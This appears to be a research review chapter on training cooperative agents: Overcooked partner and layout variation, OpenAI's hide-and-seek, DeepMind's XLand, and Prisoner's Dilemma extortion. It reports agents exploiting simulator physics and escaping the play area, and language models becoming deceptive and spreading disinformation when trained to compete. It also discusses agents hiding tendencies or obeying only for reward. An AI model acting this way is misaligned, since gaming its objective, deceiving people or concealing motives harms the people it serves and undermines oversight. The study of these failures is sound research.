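Bhati's teammates all came from the same kind of joint training and differed mainly in how long they had trained. Fictitious co-play (FCP) uses a wider range of teammates. It trains several self-play agents from different random seeds, saves each at several stages, and trains a new learner with the whole frozen population. The learner encounters different conventions as well as different levels of skill. In Dual Destination, it can learn to go up when its partner goes down, and vice versa. Jha and colleagues found that FCP handled new partners better than self-play did, but failed when the green cells moved.

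Cross-environment cooperation keeps self-play but varies the layout. In Dual Destination, training placed the agents and green cells at random in every episode and never used the original arrangement. On that arrangement, with new partners, the agents scored 0.931 out of 1. An ideal partner that needs three steps to reach its cell and then stays there for 97 would score (97 × 2 − 3)/200, or 0.955. A plausible explanation is that a rule like "red goes up" is useless when the cells can be anywhere, so the agents need a rule that depends on where everyone is, and two separately trained agents are more likely to agree on such a rule.

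For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random where the cooks can reach them, and rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained cross-environment agents on generated kitchens, excluding the five originals, and compared them with FCP and E3T. E3T is a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. Every method trained for 3 billion steps, with six seeds each. In cross-play on the original kitchens, the cross-environment agents outscored both FCP and E3T, even though FCP and E3T had trained on those kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero.

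Training the cross-environment agents for another 100 million steps on a single kitchen improved their cross-play there but made them worse on new kitchens. A designer who knows where the agent will work may accept this, but for an agent that has to move between workplaces, specialising this way would undo part of the benefit of the varied training.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring with the agents. The cross-environment agents scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, even though people rated them as better partners. They also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, and that adapting to people who play poorly can lower the score. Because the agents shared a reward with their partners, this behaviour is evidence only of skill, not of consideration.

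### When the curriculum chooses the kitchen

The cross-environment agents saw kitchens in random order. A curriculum could instead match kitchens to the learner's current ability, an approach called unsupervised environment design. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such methods. Agents train on generated layouts and are then tested on human-designed ones, both with copies of themselves and with unknown partners.

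The researchers compared random layouts with three automatic curricula. PLR replays layouts that seem useful for learning, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. PAIRED trains an agent to design layouts and rewards it when one learner does much better than another, because the layout is then possible but not yet mastered by both. The researchers trained agents with each method for about 400 million steps, using five seeds. The table shows the average return on the five standard layouts when agents with the best-performing network played with copies of themselves.

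| Training layouts | Average return |
|---|---:|
| PLR | 0.68 |
| ACCEL | 0.61 |
| Random | 4.21 |
| PAIRED | 13.12 |
| The five test layouts themselves | 216.76 |

Each soup earned 20 points, so PAIRED's agents delivered about two soups every three games, while agents trained on the test layouts delivered nearly 11 per game. With a more conventional neural network, PAIRED's return fell to 0.52, below that of training on random layouts. With unknown partners, the best PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random.

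Part of the trouble was that an automatic curriculum can only choose among the tasks its generator produces. The generators here did not check whether a kitchen layout was solvable, and about a quarter of the random ones were not. The curricula also tended to drift towards open, simple kitchens where early success was easy, which gave the agents little practice in narrow corridors or in depending on a partner.

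Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the cross-environment agents and tested them on 32 other layouts, made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple kitchens. The average return was 0.46, or about one soup in 43 games, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED. They describe this analysis as preliminary, but it suggests that the earlier success may not extend to other layouts. Jha's generator took its walls from the five test kitchens, so the agents had trained in rooms shaped like the ones they were tested in. The two studies differ in solvability, wall shapes and length of training, and it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

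*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), which used 6,000 generated kitchens, reports a more favourable result. On five unseen layouts, its agent outscored agents trained with the other methods when cooking with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. These proxies are cheaper to use than volunteers but don't adapt as a person would.

### Varying both at once

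Training on varied layouts weakens private conventions but doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained across many environments did well when the goals moved, but worse when they had a new partner. Agents trained across many Overcooked kitchens also developed different habits. From the same position in Coordination Ring, some went clockwise and others counterclockwise.

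Zhang and colleagues used these differences for training. They trained a population of cross-environment agents, saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new learner with these frozen copies across many kitchens. In the foraging game, a learner trained this way earned about twice as much as ordinary cross-environment agents when both the goals and the partner were new. In Overcooked, 73 people played with agents from six methods. Zhang and colleagues' method earned the highest return, and the participants rated it the most adaptable. The six methods did not include E3T, which had beaten cross-environment training in Jha's study with people.

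The learner also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. Its cross-play scores were clearly lower without this extra task. Jha and colleagues had earlier trained standard networks with varied partners and kitchens, but Zhang and colleagues report that these networks did not perform well. Varied training can apparently fail when the learner has no good way to keep track of the variation.

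Prediction seems to have helped the learner work out how skilled its partner was. The researchers could tell from the learner's internal state whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. In one position in Coordination Ring, the learner put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained and likely to add another. With a less trained partner, it walked to a different pot, where its onion completed a soup. In Bhati's study, a student met one skill level at a time, so it had little need to tell them apart.

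Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, so the combined method, which trains six partners and a learner, needs seven times the experience of a single cross-environment agent. The comparison does not show how much a single agent would have gained from that much training.

### Adapting to a partner during play

An agent can also learn to adapt to a new partner by using records of past episodes with that partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called *CooT* to do this in context in a simulated kitchen. They first gave partner agents hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes. For each partner, they trained a second agent to respond to it as well as possible. CooT learned from 36 of these best-response agents. Given records of five past episodes with a partner and the current state of the kitchen, it had to predict what the best-response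 agent would do.

In tests on five layouts with unseen partners, CooT averaged 68.8 points. HSP, which trains a single policy with the same kind of partner population, averaged 56.2. Updating HSP's weights during the test raised its score only to 56.3. CooT improved over roughly the first 15 episodes with a new partner. After a switch to a different partner partway through, it recovered within six episodes.

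The advantage depended on the kitchen. CooT scored about the same as HSP in the standard Coordination Ring and in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work fairly independently, but it scored 46.0 to HSP's 29.4 in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) identifies the relevant condition, which is that the learner's best policy must depend on characteristics of the partner that it can't observe directly. An agent gains nothing from studying its partner if the same behaviour works with everyone.

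In a study with 36 people, CooT also earned the highest average return, and half of them chose it as the best of four partners. Each person played eight rounds in a row with the same agent, which gave CooT time to adapt. CooT still depended on varied training, and its performance fell by 24% when it trained with 12 partners instead of 36. The human study is stronger evidence that CooT can adapt to strangers than the simulated tests, because the simulated partners, though new to CooT, were generated by the same hidden-preference procedure as its training partners.

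### Difficult partners that do not sabotage the task

A random population may not contain the partner that would expose a learner's weakness. The obvious remedy is to train an adversary to lower the learner's reward, but in a common-interest game it can do so simply by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. A game like the one they use to explain it has the following shared rewards:

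| | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Learner chooses A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Learner chooses B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary will always choose E, which leaves the learner with nothing to learn because it gets −1 whatever it does. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only partners whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the learner might adopt. This rules out E, since C and D are always better. If the learner always chooses A, the adversary now chooses D, which is the best response to a learner that chooses B. The learner can then improve by choosing B more often. It ends up choosing each action half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any allowed partner.

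In larger games, rational policy gradient enforces this condition with an extra agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it maximises its own reward. The manipulator adjusts its play so that what the adversary learns there lowers the learner's reward in the original game. This is a form of opponent shaping. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

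In Cramped Room, the smallest of the standard kitchens, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner found by this method. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise, but the new partner moved counterclockwise, as an unfamiliar partner easily could.

Lauffer and colleagues also applied rational policy gradient to adversarial diversity, which trains agents to score well with themselves but badly with one another, to produce a varied population. In Cramped Room, agents trained with two earlier versions of this approach appeared to meet this goal, scoring 240 and 220 in self-play but only 1.25 and 2 in cross-play, but they got the low scores by standing in front of the plate dispenser whenever they met the other agent. They could make soup, but training had rewarded them for obstructing unfamiliar partners. With rational policy gradient, agents scored 240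 in both self-play and cross-play, which suggests that there are few incompatible ways to work in this kitchen once agents can adapt.

Agents trained with this version of adversarial diversity also cooperated well with nearly any partner in Forced Coordination, and they did much better than self-play agents in cross-play on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. These tests used five training runs per method, and all the partners were trained agents. However, training with partners that were hard in one way didn't prepare agents for every other kind of difficulty. In a coin-collecting game where agents couldn't see their partner's position, one type of attack reduced their average reward from 0.98 to 0.25, not far above the 0.16 of self-play agents. Agents trained with a different objective, based on PAIRED, averaged 0.84 under the same attack.

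### Matching the variation to what will change

If an agent will always work in the same place, there is little reason to train it on thousands of layouts. Its main risk is unfamiliar partners, which training with varied partners addresses. The ability to adapt in context is most valuable when people will use the agent repeatedly. If the place will change, varying partners on one layout is not enough, since FCP and E3T scored zero on new kitchens. The training tasks then have to be solvable and include the bottlenecks the agent will meet later. If both partners and places will change, the results from Zhang and colleagues favour varying both in training, provided the learner can make use of the extra variety.

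The case for a particular order is weaker. Bhati's comparison can't separate the effect of the order from that of the last teammate, and random order was enough for Jha's agents to do well in kitchens with familiar walls. Adaptive selection is more promising than a fixed sequence from weak to strong or strong to weak. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, generate partners during training and select those the agent can currently learn most from. Their method can select layouts at the same time, and it outperformed methods with and without partner populations, including on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. People also rated its agents as more adaptive and less frustrating. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, also replace the fixed population with continuing training, guided by regret, the gap between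 the reward a team gets and the reward it could have got. When paired with unseen teammates in Overcooked and a foraging game, their agents did better than those trained with the comparison methods.

In all these games, a partner that does its job well also helps the learner. Learning from a mixed pool of co-players is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a skilled co-player may use information about the learner to exploit it.

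## Competition between teams in hide-and-seek

In team competition, each agent shares a reward with its teammates and loses whatever the other team gains, so the same environment trains it to help its teammates and obstruct its opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of training with a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world.

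### Rules and rewards

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents can move, grab a nearby object and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. It also knows which team each agent belongs to.

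An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At each later step, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite score. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

This reward makes each hider depend on its most exposed teammate. Suppose three hiders each have an independent 90% chance of being out of sight at a given step. All three are hidden with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, so each earns an average reward of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If one hider makes a teammate completely safe, the probability rises to 0.81 and each hider's average reward to 0.62. A hider therefore gains as much from protecting a teammate as from protecting itself. Seekers depend on each other less, because one seeker that sees one hider earns the full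 reward for its whole team.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play. All the agents used the same policy, but each acted on its own observations. During training, a second network estimated future rewards from the complete state of the game, including what the agents couldn't see. Agents trained with the same amount of computation but without this extra information never got past the third of the six stages described below.

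### Six strategies

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. Then each team found ways to defeat the other's latest strategy:

| New strategy | Team | Total episodes of training |
|---|---|---:|
| Building shelters from boxes and walls | Hiders | about 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | Seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | about 110 million |
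| Riding on boxes to reach the shelter | Seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | later still |

After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Riding a box worked because the simulation let an agent move while gripping the box it stood on, which moved the box too. The hiders responded by using the preparation phase to lock every box they weren't going to build with.

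Box riding exploits an unrealistic feature of the simulated physics. Some hiders also exploited the simulation by learning to leave the play area, using boxes to shield themselves from view. Competition rewards any strategy that beats the opponent, including ones the designer would rather exclude.

Team competition in hide-and-seek also needs a lot of training. In a separate comparison of training scales, agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours on a large distributed system, to learn to defend against ramps. With much smaller batches of experience per update, training never succeeded. The main results come from three runs.

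VACL later trained a seeker to use ramps by choosing suitable layouts, so competition between teams isn't the only way to teach these skills. But by then, researchers already knew that ramp use was worth teaching. In the original experiment, the hiders' shelters made ramps necessary for the seekers, although nobody had chosen ramp use as a goal.

### What teammates contributed

When building a shelter, hiders often fetched one box each. In a simpler arena with a single fixed room, one hider pulled the ramp inside while another dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

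Baker and colleagues also counted how many boxes the hiders locked during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25% more than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers conclude that larger teams can divide the work and achieve things a smaller team could not. But each member of a team of three locked only about 45 boxes for every 100 that a lone hider locked. The limited supply of boxes and time spent on other jobs may explain part of this difference, so the count doesn't measure how well the hiders coordinated.

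Agents reached all six stages of strategy even without teammates, in games of one hider against one seeker, as long as the arena had walls. Without walls, teams of one to three still reached four stages, but single hiders and seekers reached only two, and the hiders used boxes as movable shields. One possible reason is that one hider cannot move enough boxes in time to build a shelter in an open arena. Another, which Baker and colleagues favour, is that more varied training helps agents discover new strategies, and changing the team size from game to game adds variety. Comparing fixed teams of one with fixed teams of three would help to separate these explanations.

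### Modest transfer to other tasks

To test whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents skills useful in other tasks, the researchers trained the agents' networks further on five new tasks. They compared these networks with ones trained from scratch and ones from agents that had been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both alternatives on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, discovering the right order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents' networks at counting objects that had moved out of sight. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as networks trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though building shelters had been the hiders' main skill.

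Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills learned in hide-and-seek were too entangled with the rest of the policy for the agents to reuse them. Comparisons of networks saved at different stages of training support this. Final-stage networks did 20% better than first-stage networks at locking a box and returning to the starting point, which requires memory. But on the building tasks, later networks did about as well as those from the first stage, when the agents had not yet used any tools.

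Each of these five tasks involves only one agent, so the results can't show whether the agents had learned to cooperate more generally. The hiders kept playing well in teams slightly larger than those in training, but the extra teammates were copies of the same policy, so this tested team size rather than cooperation with unfamiliar agents.

### Why a rival's progress sets new tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had set out the theory behind such experiments a few months earlier, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. To illustrate the limit of learning alone, they describe a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place them all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into Go.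 The rules are still simple, but a good strategy now depends on what the opponent does.

In games like hide-and-seek, an agent must learn which strategy to choose and how to carry it out through small actions such as turning and grabbing. When a rival changes strategy, a different response becomes best, and the agent must learn the actions for that response. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how good one policy is relative to others. For example, a seeker that dragged a ramp around was wasting time it could have spent chasing until the hiders built shelters, after which the same behaviour could earn a reward.

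This helps with exploration because changes in the rival lead the agent into unfamiliar situations while it keeps pursuing reward. The agent doesn't have to give up reward deliberately to try something new. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

The process can still cycle through the same strategies. This can happen if two agents play rock-paper-scissors and each trains only against the other's latest strategy. If the first plays rock, the second learns paper. The first then learns scissors, the second learns rock, and eventually both are back where they started. Each change helps against the current opponent, but neither agent gets better overall.

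Forgetting can cause the same problem in richer games. If seekers stop practising against a strategy that hiders have abandoned, they may forget how to beat it, and the hiders can then benefit from returning to it. The usual remedy is to train against many varied past opponents as well as the newest one. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every choice scores the same on average, so an agent gains nothing by adapting to its opponent's latest change. Some forgetting is harmless, though. The Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves during self-play and later dropped some of them for new variations.

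An autocurriculum can also stall because there is little left to discover. In games with few strategies, players are likely to approach an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Baker and colleagues think their version of hide-and-seek will probably not go beyond six stages. The autocurriculum ended earlier when they reduced the variety of the arenas. Only two stages appeared with one agent per team, fixed starting positions and no walls.

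### Whether rivalry makes a group cooperate

Leibo and colleagues also consider challenges that arise inside a group. A group generally works best when its members don't compete much with one another, but each member may do better by taking more than its share. Rules and penalties can change this, but enforcing them takes effort that each member would rather leave to the others, so solving one social dilemma can create another.

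Competition with other groups may make such problems easier to solve. Leibo and colleagues point to ants and other social insects, whose colonies are more likely to beat rivals if their own members cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a player gains half a point by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the two players also form a team that competes for a prize worth 2 points to each member, and each player who cooperates raises the team's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Cooperating still loses a player half a point, but it adds an expected 0.6 points from the prize. If the prize is worth only 1 point each, cooperating adds only 0.3 points, so defecting is again the better choice.

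Cooperation between teammates may depend entirely on having a rival team. An experimenter could test this by removing the rival. An agent that cooperated only to win would then have a reason to defect, while one that has come to value its teammate's reward might continue to cooperate.

Leibo and colleagues leave open whether competition between groups aligns the interests of their members, and what happens if members can leave for a more successful team. The hide-and-seek experiment can't answer either question, because Baker and colleagues gave all teammates the same reward and kept the teams fixed, so no hider could gain at another's expense or change sides. The experiment shows that agents whose designers have given them a common interest can learn to coordinate against an opponent.

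### XLand's mixture of games

A broader environment can include common interests, conflict and everything in between. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained agents in XLand, a large collection of games for two or three players in simulated 3D worlds. Each player has a goal made up of simple conditions, such as holding a black cube or being near a purple sphere, and earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is met. Players know their own goals but not each other's.

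Stooke and colleagues measure how cooperative a game is by listing every combination of its conditions being true or false. They then calculate

cooperativeness = (combinations that reward all players) / (combinations that reward at least one player).

Competitiveness is 1 minus cooperativeness. If two players have the same goal, the game has a cooperativeness of 1. Hide-and-seek has a cooperativeness of 0, because a seeker sees a hider exactly when the hider fails to stay out of sight.

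The measure is less clear between the two extremes. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. At least one player earns a reward in three of the four combinations, and both do in only one, so the cooperativeness is 1/3. The game counts as two-thirds competitive even though neither player has to get in the other's way. A high competitiveness score can therefore mean that the players' goals are unrelated rather than opposed.

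Randomly written goals almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the researchers used a search procedure that started with a random pair of goals and a target level of competitiveness. It made small changes to one goal at a time, such as adding a condition or copying part of the other player's goal and reversing it, and kept the change that brought the game closest to the target. A second target was for balance, meaning whether one side had a built-in advantage. By varying both targets, the researchers produced games that ranged from cooperative to competitive and from balanced to one-sided.

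Even a good mixture contains many games that are useless to a particular learner. Before training on a game, XLand therefore has the current agent and a control agent that acts at random play it ten times each. The agent trains on the game only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent usually does better than the control, so its actions make a difference.
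3. The control does not do well, so the game is not trivially easy.

The exact thresholds also changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once. When one was clearly better than another, they copied its weights and thresholds to the weaker agent, with small changes to the thresholds. They trained five generations this way. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and had the best agents from earlier generations as co-players.

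From the third generation on, the selected games became more competitive and the co-players stronger, although nobody had set either as a goal. A plausible explanation is that in a game with a shared goal, a strong co-player may do all the work, so even the random control scores well and the game fails the third test. In a competitive game, a strong co-player makes success harder and leaves more to learn. A filter like this may remove cooperative games in which the learner could be idle, like the students in Bhati's experiment who left the deliveries to their partner. But it can also reduce the time agents spend on common interests, so a designer who wants them to practise cooperation may need to reserve some training for it.

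XLand's final agent earned some reward in every new test task that a person could solve, and it performed well at hide-and-seek without training on it. Its skills transferred much more widely than those of Baker and colleagues' agents, but XLand's agents also trained on a far wider range of goals.

To study cooperation more closely, Stooke and colleagues saved the final agent at 13 points during training and had each version play itself and every other version in 1,000 worlds per pairing. In one game, an agent could complete its goal with either of two spheres, but its co-player needed one of them for a different purpose. When playing with copies of themselves, later versions more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, although this did not necessarily raise their scores.

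Another game was a variant of Chicken, a social dilemma in which each player can yield or try to dominate. Later versions of the agents yielded more often when playing with copies of themselves, but became more likely to dominate against early versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires both sides to be capable of it, so it may be harder with a weaker co-player.

Exploitation would produce the same pattern. Suppose that two players each get 2 if both yield and 0 if both push, and that if only one pushes, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If the co-player yields with probability *q*, yielding earns 1 + *q* on average and pushing earns 3*q*, so pushing is better whenever *q* is above one half. A weak co-player that can't push effectively is much like one that usually yields, so an agent that maximizes only its own reward would dominate it. Pairing the agent with a skilled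 co-player that always yields would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the agent still dominated, the co-player's lack of skill could not be the reason.

### The same skills can serve coercion

Coercion means getting others to act against their interests by force or threats. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that it can be hard to learn to cooperate well without also learning to coerce and compete. Competition between teams is a good example because it rewards an agent for working well with its teammates and for limiting what its opponents can do.

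In one variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues put three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and 50 food pellets in an open arena. The seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large wall around the food. Instead, the hiders imprisoned the seekers, which required good timing and a division of labour. During the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to trap them there without blocking its teammates' way out.

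Agents in XLand can similarly learn to influence others. In one test, the co-player tried to stay near the agent, and the agent earned a reward when the co-player stood on a particular floor. The agent failed at first, but learned to lure the co-player there after about 30 minutes of further training. The same skill could help an agent guide a lost partner to safety or lead a rival into a trap.

The two therefore probably cannot be completely separated as capabilities. Separating them as dispositions is more promising, since an agent can learn to use a skill for some purposes and not others. In hide-and-seek, agents can always see who is on which team, so they can learn to help teammates and obstruct opponents. But an agent may treat everyone without a team label as an opponent, or keep treating former opponents as enemies after their interests align.

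An experiment could test this by giving hiders and seekers a shared reward for building one large shelter, then comparing them with agents that had practised building for just as long but had never faced an opponent. If both groups built equally well alone but the hide-and-seek agents obstructed one another more, their earlier competition would have affected their disposition. Repeating the test without team labels would show whether the agents had learned to help only those marked as teammates.

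Designers might also try to use competition to teach skills and correct the resulting dispositions later. This is risky because some tendencies, such as taking control of resources, are useful in almost any competitive game, so agents practise them throughout a long period of training. A short final stage with friendlier tasks may teach an agent to hide those tendencies rather than lose them. A more cautious curriculum would include human instructions from early on and reward agents for following them even when this meant giving up an advantage. But an agent could also learn to obey only because obedience is rewarded, which is the problem of hidden motives that Perrault and Wilder describe. Testing whether the agent still obeys when it could gain more by disobeying would provide some evidence of its motive.

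### Language models that compete

Competitive training can build general abilities in language models too. *SPIRAL* (2025), partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that reinforcement learning through self-play on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, encourages reasoning. Better reasoning is useful for finding agreements that benefit everyone, but it is equally useful for deception, so it doesn't show whether a model has become more or less inclined to cooperate.

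El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at behaviour more directly. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. The models became more successful, but also less honest:

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
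| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These problems appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, although a relative increase doesn't show how common it was at the start.

The harm also fell on different parties than in hide-and-seek, where the agents obstructed their opponents. Here the models learned to beat other sellers by misleading buyers, who are potential partners because a buyer and a seller can both gain from an honest sale. Each model competed for itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether rivalry between teams would have improved cooperation within them. Rivalry may not be the whole cause of the deception either, since a seller with no competitors can also earn more by lying. Measuring the effect of competition would require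 a comparison with models trained to sell without rivals.

What the audience rewards probably matters as much as the competition itself. Suppose a sale earns 1 point, an honest pitch succeeds 50% of the time and a false one succeeds 60% of the time. Training on sales alone favours the false pitch. If a share *d* of deceived buyers detect the lie and get their money back, a false pitch earns an average of 0.6 × (1 − *d*) points. The honest pitch then earns more on average when *d* is above one sixth, even though the sellers are still competing.

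## Hidden information about co-players

The hide-and-seek agents could always see who was on which team, so they never had to work out whether another agent would help or obstruct them. A designer can withhold this information. Agents that have to infer what a co-player is like from its actions have a reason to watch and respond, and an agent that responds gives its co-players a reason to treat it well. One set of experiments on social dilemmas applies this idea by not telling agents what kind of co-player they have met, and another by making them unsure how much of their own reward depends on how well the co-player does.

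### A pool of unlabelled co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma in 100-round episodes. As in the version used earlier, two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got 0, but a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1. An agent that cooperates therefore lowers its own score by 1 point and raises its co-player's by 2, whatever the co-player does.

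Each learner played half its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. The researchers drew each probability at random between 0 and 1. The learners could see everything that had happened so far in the episode, but had no label showing which kind of co-player they faced.

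Only some fixed strategies make cooperation worthwhile. Consider a simplified one that reacts only to the learner's last move, cooperating with probability *a* if the learner cooperated and *b* if it defected. By cooperating, the learner gives up 1 point now and raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by *a* − *b*. That cooperation is worth 2 points, so cooperating pays when

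2(*a* − *b*) > 1, that is, when *a* − *b* > 1/2.

If *a* and *b* are random numbers between 0 and 1, this is true one time in eight. A learner that always defects would choose well with most of these co-players but miss the gains from the rest. To do well with all of them, a learner has to test each co-player early in the episode and then adapt, which is a form of in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, and the learners came to cooperate with each other under both. A2C is a standard form of reinforcement learning. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict how whole games unfold, including the agent's own moves, and then favours actions that lead to high rewards when the network simulates the next 15 rounds.

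The learners ended up defecting when the researchers changed the training in either of two ways. In one variant, each learner received, at the start of the episode, either the five probabilities of its co-player's fixed strategy or a marker indicating that the co-player was another learner. In the other, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so each learner trained only with another learner.

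The rule above helps explain why training only with another learner fails. An untrained co-player ignores what the learner does, so *a* equals *b*, and cooperating loses the learner a point and gains it nothing. Both agents learn to defect before either learns to respond. Labels may lead to the same result by splitting training into two separate problems. Against a fixed strategy, the learner can choose its reply from the probabilities it receives, without testing the co-player. It can also treat labelled learners as a separate case, and in those episodes it is again training only with another learner.

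### Why adaptation invites extortion

It isn't obvious why practice with random strategies should make two learners cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues trace the effect to extortion, a way of playing that Press and Dyson (2012) described in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. Let *s*₁ be the extorter's average score per round and *s*₂ the co-player's. If mutual defection pays 0, the extorter enforces

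*s*₁ = *χs*₂,

where *χ*, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If mutual defection pays something else, the same relation holds for what each player gets above that amount.

With the payoffs in Weis's experiment, one strategy with an extortion factor of 3 cooperates with probability 5/7 if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and defects if the co-player defected. A co-player that always cooperates then averages 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43 a round, while the extorter averages 5/7 + 2 × 2/7 = 9/7, or about 1.29. A co-player that always defects soon gets 0 a round. The co-player therefore does best by always cooperating, although the extorter then scores three times as much. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1, so it enforces equal scores.

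The extorter has to leave the co-player some incentive to cooperate. If it returned cooperation less than half the time, the co-player would do better by defecting. Within this limit, an agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score is an ideal victim. Press and Dyson simulated such agents against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5, and every one of them moved step by step to the outcome that was best for the extorter. The co-player can resist only by refusing the extorter's terms and accepting a lower score for a while, in the hope that the terms will change. This cannot work if the extorter's strategy is fixed.

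Weis and colleagues tested whether in-context learning makes an agent vulnerable in this way. They first trained an agent only with co-players that used random fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply to a co-player within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's in-context adaptation to get more than an equal share.

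The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 a round, which was more than its co-player earned but less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The new A2C agent exploited its co-player more, earning about 1.25. Its irregular play suggests that it had found a particular weakness in the frozen A2C agent, while the PPI agent's play looked more like ordinary extortion.

### When two extorters meet

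If two extorters never change strategy and each guarantees itself three times the other's score, they must both get nothing. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge of Press and Dyson's paper. If two agents that use the 5/7 strategy begin by cooperating, the chance that each cooperates is 5/7 in the next round, 25/49 in the one after that, and under 4% ten rounds after the start.

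If the extorters are still learning, however, each faces a co-player that rewards cooperation. Cooperating loses an agent 1 point but raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by 5/7, which gains the agent 10/7 points on average. Training therefore makes each agent cooperate more. As each returns cooperation more reliably, the other's incentive to cooperate also grows. If both continue to defect in response to defection, they approach tit-for-tat. Researchers call this mutual shaping because each agent's attempt to shape the other has made both more cooperative.

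To test this link, Weis and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort and trained them together. The PPI agents became more cooperative within each episode, and further training reinforced the change. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

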